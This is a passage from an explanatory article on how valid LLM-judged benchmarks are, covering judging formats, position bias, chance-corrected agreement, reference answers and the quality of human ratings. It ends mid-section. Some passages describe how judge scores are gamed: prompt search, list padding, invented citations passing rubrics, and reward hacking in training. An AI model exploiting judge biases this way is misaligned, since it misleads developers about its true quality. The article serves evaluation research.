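# How valid are benchmarks judged by language models, and how can they be gamed?

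## What is an LLM-judged benchmark, and what would make it valid?

An LLM-judged benchmark, or judged benchmark for short, is a fixed set of tasks on which one large language model (LLM), called the LLM judge, scores what other models produce. Developers use these benchmarks when no simple program can check the answer, as with a blog post, a reply to a worried patient or a role-play conversation. They publish the results on leaderboards and also use judges' scores as a reward when they train models.

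People often confuse how closely a judge's scores track quality on the answers models ordinarily give with how closely they track it after a person or training procedure has searched for answers that score highly. A judge can do well on ordinary answers and still fail badly under that kind of search.

### From a task to a leaderboard

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, one of the early benchmarks judged by a language model. Current ones still follow much the same steps. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions. One asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The model under test writes both replies, and a script pastes the conversation into a judge prompt, a template that specifies what to assess and how to set out the verdict. The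 judge, GPT-4 in 2023, grades each turn out of ten, and the benchmark score is the mean of all 160 grades. GPT-4, grading itself, scored 8.99, and LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, scored 2.61.

Changing one grade from 6 to 9 moves the mean by less than 0.02, so an isolated misjudgement hardly matters. The mean shifts much more when the same error recurs on most items.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function, $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$, where $X_n$ is the set of $n$ answers being judged, $C$ is everything else in the prompt (instructions, criteria, worked examples), $\theta$ is the judge model's parameters and $R$ is the verdict. Because the verdict depends on both $C$ and $\theta$, the prompt and the judge model are both parts of the measuring instrument. Rewording the prompt or upgrading the judge therefore creates a different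 benchmark, even if its name stays the same.

Before LLM judges, researchers mostly scored generated text with word-overlap metrics or human raters. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. They work poorly for open-ended requests, since an excellent post about Hawaii may share almost no phrasing with the reference post. Human raters can recognize a good post whatever its phrasing, but they are slow and expensive. Multiple-choice tests also missed changes in how models respond to open-ended requests. When Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected chat conversations, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3, while its score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 judges, rose from 2.74 to 5.95. They attributed the MT-Bench gain to the model learning a style that GPT-4 prefers, and that people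 approximately prefer too. The validity of such a benchmark depends partly on whether learning that style makes a model better.

The method spread fast. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists among its early adopters G-Eval, for text-generation tasks such as summarisation, and AlpacaEval, for instruction-following. AlpacaEval later added a correction for answer length.

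Several judged benchmarks were in active use in late 2026, going by Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the handbook of a company that tests new models and publishes rankings:

- GDPval-AA v2.1 sets 220 professional tasks, such as drawing up a one-page stage plot for a touring band, and a panel of judges compares the finished files.
- HealthBench Professional has 525 health conversations, and GPT-5.4 grades the replies against written criteria, with an adjustment for length.
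- HLE-Diamond has 1,000 hard academic questions, and an LLM checks only whether the final answer equals the known one.
- AA-PersonalityBench has judges rate 30 personality traits in how models communicate.

PersonaGym and similar role-play benchmarks are meant to measure persona fidelity, which is how closely a model's behaviour fits a character it was told to adopt. The personality benchmark does not measure this.

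### The judging formats

MT-Bench's grades out of ten are an example of pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one answer at a time. This scales well because adding a model requires only 160 grades for that model's own answers. But no standard outside the judge defines what a 7 means. Zheng and colleagues expected such grades to shift more than comparisons would if the judge model changed, and to miss small differences between similar answers.

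In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Comparing every pair of models gets expensive (20 models make 190 pairs), so many benchmarks fit a rating to the comparisons they have. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. On the November 2026 leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating had an interval of about 26 points either way, so the order of the top three means very little.

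Pairwise judging has a well-known defect called position bias. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, and a few favour the second. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing judges the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time. Claude-v1 did so 23.8% of the time and favoured the first answer 75.0% of the time. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart.

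The standard remedy is order swapping. The benchmark calls the judge twice, once with each order, and records a win only if the same answer wins both times; otherwise it records a tie. This stops position from deciding the winner, but it doubles the cost and can't show which answer is better when the two verdicts conflict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points for three judges on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. If inconsistent verdicts became ties there, as they do in MT-Bench, each tie would have counted as a miss, because every LLMBar pair has a right answer.

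Rubric grading replaces the overall impression with a written list of criteria, often weighted, that the judge checks one by one. In its published prompt for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of simulated multi-week office projects, Artificial Analysis tells the judge to pass an item only if the submitted file itself shows that the criterion is met, and to give no partial credit. The judge never sees the source files that a submission cites, so it is told to assess citations on whether they are present, specific and well-formed. That instruction is sensible given what the judge can see, but it means that an invented citation in the right form would pass.

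How a benchmark combines its criteria matters as much as the criteria themselves. GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, uses all-pass scoring, which means an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. In one example from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.5 Flash met 90.9% of the criteria on a question about the genetics of a connective-tissue disorder, but failed the task. A benchmark that gave partial credit might have scored the same answer 0.91. All-pass scoring also magnifies the judge's mistakes. GDP.pdf has about thirteen criteria per task, so if a judge wrongly rejected 2% of satisfied criteria, independently of one another, a flawless answer would fail almost a quarter of the time.

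Grading against a reference answer gives the judge a known solution to compare with. Zheng and colleagues found that, without a reference, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong working in the prompt misled it. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and put that solution into the judge prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. HLE-Diamond takes this format furthest, since its judge only has to decide whether two answers are the same. This leaves less room for the judge's taste than any other format here, but it works only for questions with one right answer.

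Benchmarks can mix judging formats. According to Artificial Analysis, AA-Briefcase uses pass-or-fail checks for instructions, evidence and conclusions, and pairwise comparison for depth of analysis and presentation.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on the same item. Validity is how well the score reflects the quality it is said to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take the distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error affects reliability and systematic error affects validity. Some papers use "reliability" more broadly, such as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), where it also covers accuracy against human or expert labels.

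Norman and colleagues illustrate why the distinction matters with a hypothetical judge that always picks the answer shown first. It will give the same verdicts tomorrow, so its test-retest reliability is perfect, but its verdicts carry no information about the answers. If the better answer comes first half the time, the judge is right half the time. A new model wins every comparison if the benchmark always shows its answer first. Judging each pair again with the order swapped exposes the problem, because every pair then ends in a tie.

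Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested show milder versions of this. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, but when comparisons were run in both orders, Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 62%. Each position should win half the time.

Some reliability statistics barely describe the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers and computed KR-20, a measure of an exam's internal consistency. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. The 0.52 therefore mostly reflects a property of the answer set rather than the judge's reliability.

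In the usual workflow for LLM judges, which Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLJ Cards*, researchers choose criteria, tune the judge's prompt, score everything, and then correlate the judge's scores with a reference measure, typically human ratings. Zheng and colleagues did something close to this when they reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. Measurement theorists call this agreement convergent validity, which is one of several kinds of validity. A benchmark of writing quality should also have criteria that cover what makes writing good (content validity). Its scores should not track something other than quality, such as length (discriminant validity), and they should predict things that quality ought to predict, such as which text readers choose (predictive validity). Consequential validity, which concerns what happens once people act on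 the scores, gets the least attention, although gaming is one of those consequences.

Even the correlation can mislead if the judge and the humans were given different tasks. In their 2025 paper, Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers had used SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. One later team had its judge score each summary alone from 1 to 3. Another used a scale up to 100 and described the low end as "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. A third didn't define fluency.

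### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a decomposition that makes the rest of the subject much easier to think about. For a task $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

or, in words, judge score = true quality + bias + noise. Noise $\varepsilon$ varies from one call to the next and shrinks with averaging over repeated verdicts. Bias $B$ belongs to the answer: the same feature earns the same undeserved points each time, so averaging does nothing to it. Nobody observes true quality directly, and human ratings are only an estimate of it.

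Zhu's experiment comes close to isolating bias, because each answer was written to contain or lack each of ten specific claims. Where a claim was missing, the answer usually had a sentence on the same sub-topic that asserted something else. The judge accepted 10.4% of missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present. Pure noise would have produced errors in both directions, but almost all of these errors were lenient, and the judge's totals were 0.46 points too high out of ten. The totals still correlated with the correct ones at 0.921, since adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. The errors also clustered, with five of the 130 checklist lines producing 25 of the 85 mistakes.

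That clustering makes optimisation dangerous. A validation study estimates the size of bias and noise in a sample of ordinary answers. As an invented example, suppose a judge has no bias on 99 answers in 100 but gives the other one three undeserved points because it contains a certain phrase. A validation set of 100 answers would show an average bias of about 0.03 points, and researchers would reasonably call the judge excellent. Suppose someone then generates 500 answers and submits the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the 500 contains the phrase is over 99%. If the answers differ in true quality by less than three points, then, noise aside, an answer with the phrase gets the highest score, and that score is three points too high. The study's estimate was accurate for the answers it sampled, but it is almost useless for estimating the bias in an answer selected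 for its high score.

This kind of search often raises true quality too. But a point of bias raises $J$ exactly as much as a point of quality, so the search increases whichever is easier to increase.

### What the search can change

Someone who wants a higher score can change the wording of an answer, the prompt that produces answers, or the model's weights. These changes differ a lot in how many answers they affect.

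Changing an answer's wording requires access only to the model's output. Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals, doubling the number of items. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Each edit affects one answer, but anyone who finds an effective edit can reuse it on many others.

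A model's system prompt, its standing instructions, affects every answer it gives. A developer can try a few dozen versions of the prompt, score each on the benchmark and keep the best. The model itself doesn't change, and deleting the prompt undoes the effect. Since one prompt has to serve many different tasks, this search selects for habits that raise scores on nearly all of them. Developers can do this in good faith, because choosing the prompt with the best benchmark score is ordinary engineering practice, but it still tunes the answers to the judge.

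Training on the judge's score changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the judge scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, over hundreds of steps or more. The model retains what it learns this way when it is used outside the benchmark. Wang and colleagues use the decomposition to define reward hacking as a rise in the expected bias term during training while expected true quality stays flat or falls. A developer who watches only the judge's score sees it rise whether or not true quality is improving.

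## How closely do LLM judges agree with people?

The best-known figure for how well LLM judges agree with people on ordinary answers still comes from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues collected preferences from 58 experts on MT-Bench answers. Strong judges agreed with the experts over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. How meaningful that figure is depends on how often a judge would agree with people by chance and how good the people's own verdicts are.

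### Correcting for chance

Suppose a person and a judge each compare 100 pairs of answers, and each picks answer A half the time. Even if the judge were tossing a coin, the two would agree on about 50 pairs. Cohen's kappa, written $\kappa$, takes this into account:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

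With two labels, if the person picks A with frequency $a$ and the judge picks it with frequency $b$, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Here are two cases with raw agreement of 80%:

- Both raters pick A half the time. Chance agreement is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50$, so $\kappa = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60$.
- Both raters pick A 80% of the time. Chance agreement is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$, so $\kappa = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375$.

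In the second case, a judge that always answered A would also reach 80% raw agreement, but its kappa would be 0. However, kappa depends on the mix of labels as well as on the judge, so a judge with a constant error rate gets a lower kappa on a dataset where nearly every item deserves the same label.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues computed kappa for 21 judges from nine providers. They collected about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs during March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks, whose labels mean different things. In MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons, the label is the answer an expert preferred. In JudgeBench's 350 pairs, which range from mathematics and coding to creative writing, it is the objectively correct answer. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

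The table lists eight of the 21 judges to give a fair idea of the range. The last two columns show the share of pairs on which each judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | κ, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench | κ, RewardBench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Changed verdict, MT-Bench | Changed verdict, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
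| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |

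All 21 judges score between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, which measures how well they match expert preferences. On JudgeBench, which measures how well they identify the correct answer, scores range from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 match expert preferences about equally well, but Opus is far better at identifying the correct answer. Newer OpenAI models also improve on JudgeBench while barely changing on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 score 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, and 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench.

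Disagreement among experts may explain why the two judges that are excellent on JudgeBench reach a kappa of only about 0.5 on MT-Bench. If experts often disagree about which answer they prefer, even an ideal judge can't agree with all of them, so past some point a better judge won't get a higher kappa.

A judge's rank also changes a lot from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B moves the most, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. The study's main text and kappa values both give this shift as 15 places, though its abstract says 14. Eleven of the 21 judges move by at least four places. These shifts exaggerate the differences between judges, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, and the sampling error with 2,391 comparisons is somewhat over 0.01. Much of the MT-Bench order is therefore close to arbitrary. The fall in Llama's kappa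 from 0.465 to 0.283 is better evidence of a real change than its fall in rank.

Norman and colleagues measure position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the consistent but biased judges from the previous section, had the two largest biases and the two most repeatable sets of verdicts on MT-Bench. Repeatability doesn't cause the bias, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the third most repeatable judge and had a bias of only 0.038. But a developer who chose the most repeatable judge would have chosen the one with the most position bias. Newer models were not always less biased, as DeepSeek V3.2 had a bias of 0.094 and GPT-5.4 had one of 0.083.

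A judge with almost no position bias on average can still change many of its verdicts when the order of the answers changes. Minimax M2.7 favours the two positions almost equally overall, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs. Some changes favoured the first answer and some the second, so they cancelled out in the average. Some of the changes are ordinary noise, because Minimax M2.7 also had one of the lowest repeatability scores. Order matters more when the judge finds the pair hard. The median judge changed its verdict on about 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-4o-mini went from 12.7% to 38.0%.

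Norman and colleagues switched off or minimised the step-by-step reasoning that many of these models can do before answering, which probably hurt their performance most on JudgeBench's mathematics and coding. They tested only English text and no model released after March 2026. They also used only one prompt template, under which the judges showed almost no preference for longer answers. The table therefore doesn't show what kappa a newer judge would get with reasoning switched on.

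### How much of the gap is really chance?

Norman and colleagues' main finding is a gap between judges' raw agreement and their kappa, which they call kappa deflation. On MT-Bench, the gap was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement gives judges credit for matches that occur by chance, and that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

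Chance can't account for a gap that large. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the size of the gap that chance correction should produce:

$$p_o - \kappa = \frac{p_e\,(1 - p_o)}{1 - p_e}$$

With two equally common labels, $p_e$ is 0.5 and the gap between raw agreement and kappa is $1 - p_o$, so raw agreement of 0.849 would mean a kappa of about 0.70. With three equally common labels, which is how Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench, $p_e$ is one third and kappa would be about 0.77. Chance correction alone would lower 0.849 to 0.511 only if chance agreement were 0.69. With two labels, both raters would have to choose the same one about 81% of the time, which is far from balanced.

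Ties are the more likely cause. Norman and colleagues follow Zheng and colleagues in computing raw agreement only on pairs where the human expressed a preference. They don't state which pairs go into kappa, but they describe the labels as A, B or tie and put chance agreement at one third, which makes sense only if ties are included. Raw agreement and kappa would then cover different sets of pairs.

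Ties can lower kappa considerably, as an invented example shows. Suppose people call 15% of pairs ties and the judge never does. If the judge agrees with people on 84.9% of the other pairs, its agreement over all pairs is $0.85 \times 0.849 = 0.722$. If the judge and the people each choose A and B equally often, chance agreement is 0.425 and kappa is about 0.52, almost exactly what Gemini 3.1 Pro got. On the pairs where people had a preference, the invented judge's kappa is 0.70.

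RewardBench provides a useful check on the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Every pair has a chosen answer, so there are no human ties, and Norman and colleagues randomised that answer's position. Kappa should therefore be close to $2p_o - 1$. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement is 0.956, so the formula predicts a kappa of 0.912, close to the reported 0.898.

They say the gap is largest on MT-Bench because balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it. In the two worked cases above, chance agreement was 0.50 with balanced labels and 0.68 with lopsided ones.

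The advice to publish kappa next to raw agreement is still good, but a low kappa on MT-Bench reflects at least two things, chance agreement and how the judge handles pairs that people consider equal. Whether the second should count as a failure depends on what the benchmark is for. If one model is much better than the other, few pairs are close and ties hardly matter. If the models are nearly equal, people would call many pairs ties, but a judge that always names a winner must still choose one. Choosing at random only makes the win rate noisier, while choosing by the answers' position or style biases it in the comparisons where the benchmark's users most want a precise answer.

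### When the judge cannot answer the question

The wide spread on JudgeBench suggests that grading an answer depends partly on being able to produce one. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 80 two-turn conversations, containing 160 questions, each with a worked answer. One question was about how to record a two-year telephone lease in a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected answers from six models. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, counting an answer as incorrect if it contained any mistake. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no consensus or were mostly unsure.

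Five of the six models then served as judges. Because each judge had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions it had got right from those it had got wrong. In the pairwise test, every pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. These are the kappas for GPT-4o as judge:

| What GPT-4o had in its prompt | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
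|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer as reference | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human-written reference | 0.92 | 0.83 |

To tell whether a lease calculation is right, a judge has to know the right figure or be able to work it out. Otherwise, it has little to go on except how convincing the answer looks, or its own wrong solution. Putting that wrong solution in the prompt makes the grading worse, because the judge then marks down correct answers for differing from it. The earlier remedy of having GPT-4 solve each MT-Bench problem before grading it therefore helps on questions the judge can solve, but this approach lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve.

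GPT-4o had trouble grading answers to questions it had failed mostly because it didn't know the correct answers. Adding a correct reference raised its kappa on those questions from 0.30 to 0.83. The effect was even larger for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, which went from −0.08, slightly worse than chance, to 0.75. Answers to the questions a judge fails may also be harder for anyone to grade, but that can't explain these gains, because the top and bottom rows of the table use the same questions and answers.

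The reference answer has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers that people had verified. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that Krumdick and colleagues had deliberately edited to contain an error. This matters in practice because 15 of the 40 reference answers supplied with MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or had invalid reasoning. Having a person check a model's answer seems to give most of the benefit of having a person write one.

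With a correct reference, a weaker judge can also match or beat a stronger one that has no reference. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references matched GPT-4o without references on questions each model could answer (0.78 for both), and did much better on questions each had got wrong (0.63 against 0.30).

All these judges date from 2024, and today's models could answer many of the questions they failed. But the problem will probably recur on harder questions, because developers want benchmarks that the best models can't yet solve, and the best available judge is unlikely to be able to answer those questions either.

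### What the human ratings are worth

A request for a travel blog post has no single correct answer, so an LLM judge's scores can only be checked against human ratings. If those ratings are poor, low agreement with them is weak evidence about the judge's quality.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, ran into this problem with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 read the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases and wrote a legal assessment of each under different prompts. Three senior law students compared the assessments with the court's reasoning and rated how comprehensively each one carried out four legal steps, scoring each step from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the assessments using the same protocol.

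The judges agreed with one another far more than the students did. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles more than two raters and ordered scales, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people, because their consistency reflects a pattern that the models share.

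The students agreed more than their alpha of 0.09 suggests. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. But most ratings were 4 or 5, so the agreement expected by chance was very high, and alpha measures only agreement beyond chance. The same effect appeared, as a more extreme version of the second worked case, when the students judged whether a step was present. They disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases, yet their chance-corrected agreement was just 0.14.

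But if the students' ratings barely distinguish one assessment from another, they are also a poor standard for judging the judges. A formula from test theory gives a rough idea of how poor. If one rater's reliability is $r$, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three students' scores has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that knew the true quality of every assessment could be expected to correlate with that average at no more than about 0.48, the square root of its reliability. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks reasonable against that ceiling, but Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 still looks low. The study doesn't establish whether the judges share a bias or noticed real differences that the students' scores didn't reflect.

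When people agree closely with each other, human disagreement is less likely to explain a judge's weak correlation with their scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a very small language model, marking each answer out of 100. Their scores correlated at 0.967 on average, which is unusually high for such a fine scale. As judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the same score on all three attempts for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers, respectively, but their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA-3-8B also scored answers 23 points too high on average. Both judges are small models, so the result is weaker evidence about the models that now judge major benchmarks.

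Agreement also depends on which people do the rating. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 open-weight judges with the human ratings in SummEval, which come from three experts and five crowd workers. Across 1,600 summaries, the judges' estimates of quality correlated with the human estimates at 0.371. Dropping all judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters raised the correlation only to 0.408. Dropping the crowd workers as well raised it to 0.688, so the larger judges look fairly good when compared with the experts alone but mediocre when compared with all eight people.

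Sometimes careful experts differ because more than one rating is right. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. Raters may reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, and a remark's toxicity can depend on the culture it comes from. The usual validation procedure still records a single "gold" label for each item and counts any other verdict as an error.

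This can make the worse of two judges look better. In an invented example, raters must mark 100 comments as toxic or acceptable, where 60 are clear and 40 could defensibly go either way. One judge gets all 60 clear comments right and matches the recorded label on half of the others, for 80% agreement. A second judge gets ten of the clear comments wrong but matches the recorded label on 36 of the other 40, because it happens to lean the same way as the raters on ambiguous comments. It scores 86%, even though it is the only judge that made real mistakes. Asking raters to mark every label they consider defensible would expose the difference, because all of the first judge's verdicts would then count as acceptable. This is why Guerdan and colleagues emphasise how researchers collect the ratings, as well as how they compute agreement.

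Some recorded preferences may not be preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, and gave different answers months later. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

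Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated an identical prompt and reply twice, at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems salient. For example, a chatbot gave a neutral answer when asked whether a celebrity is a good role model. One person rated the answer 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% doesn't mean that most ratings reflect no real opinion. The scale of the problem is clearer from PRISM's pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, 20% of which were at least 15 points apart.

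Inattention is the simplest alternative explanation, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. They also argue that the inconsistencies aren't harmless noise, because the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, and removing those raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But noise could also produce lower averages, because on a scale that stops at 100, careless ratings of very harmful prompts can only err downwards. Either way, the changed verdicts matter for validation because a judge's measured accuracy would depend on the choice of raters.

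Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and many MT-Bench comparisons may be of that kind. Doubts about stable preferences are greatest for qualities such as harmfulness, emotional support or appropriateness. Having the same people rate a sample of items twice would show how closely they agree with themselves, and a judge shouldn't be expected to agree with them much more closely than that. But repeat ratings wouldn't reveal whether people interpret a word differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both can be consistent.

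### Whether judges and people find the same items hard

A judge can match people on average and still go wrong on different items from the ones that people struggle with. To look for this in SummEval, Cong and colleagues fitted a model from educational testing that separates the quality of a summary from the habits of its raters:

$$\log\frac{P(y = c+1)}{P(y = c)} = \theta_i - s_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

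The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives a score of $c+1$ rather than $c$. It rises with the quality of the summary, $\theta_i$, and falls with the severity of the rater, $s_r$, the difficulty of scoring well on that criterion, $\delta_d$, and the height of the step to the next score, $\tau_c$. The fitted model predicts what each rater should give each summary on each criterion. Cong and colleagues call an item hard if its actual ratings are far from these predictions, so even a terrible summary is easy if everyone rates it as predicted.

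They fitted the model separately to the people and to the judges. Hardness for people and hardness for judges correlated at only 0.089 across 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion. When they included only the three experts and the larger judges, the correlation for quality rose to 0.688, as above, but the correlation for hardness was still only 0.092. Measurement error probably explains some of the low correlation for hardness, because an average gap computed from three or eight raters is noisy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero.

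Noise is less likely to explain the differences between criteria, because each figure is averaged across 1,600 summaries. Cong and colleagues counted an item as hard if it was above the median for its group of raters. On consistency, or whether the summary's claims match the source article, 74.7% of items were hard for the judges and 50.8% for people. On coherence, or how well the summary fits together, 34.8% were hard for the judges and 57.3% for people. The judges were small, between 0.8 and 14 billion parameters, and stronger models may well check a summary against an article more steadily. But the gap on consistency persisted when Cong and colleagues kept only the larger judges and the expert raters.

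LLM judges can also disagree with people about meaning that speakers imply. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked five models to say in one sentence what a speaker in an interview with a mathematics teacher was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the sentences, and trained evaluators rated 60 of them. Claude's scores for faithfulness and correctness diverged from the human ratings of individual excerpts, especially where the interpretation was non-literal or nuanced.

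Cong and colleagues found that features of a summary and its source partly predict which cases are easy for people but hard for LLM judges. Benchmark designers could use these features to send such cases to people and leave the rest to the judge.

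## Does ranking models as people do make a benchmark valid?

Most people consult a benchmark to find out which models are better, so many developers validate its ranking instead of its individual verdicts. They run the benchmark on a few dozen models and correlate the ranking with a leaderboard based on people's votes, usually Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or for a tie. Arena, the company that now runs the site, has collected more than 82 million votes.

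The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

A benchmark that correlates highly with the Arena can predict the Arena's ranking of models like the ones its developers tested. Whether it also measures quality depends on which models the judge's mistakes favour and on what the Arena's votes measure.

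### Correlating two leaderboards

The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ models without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks,

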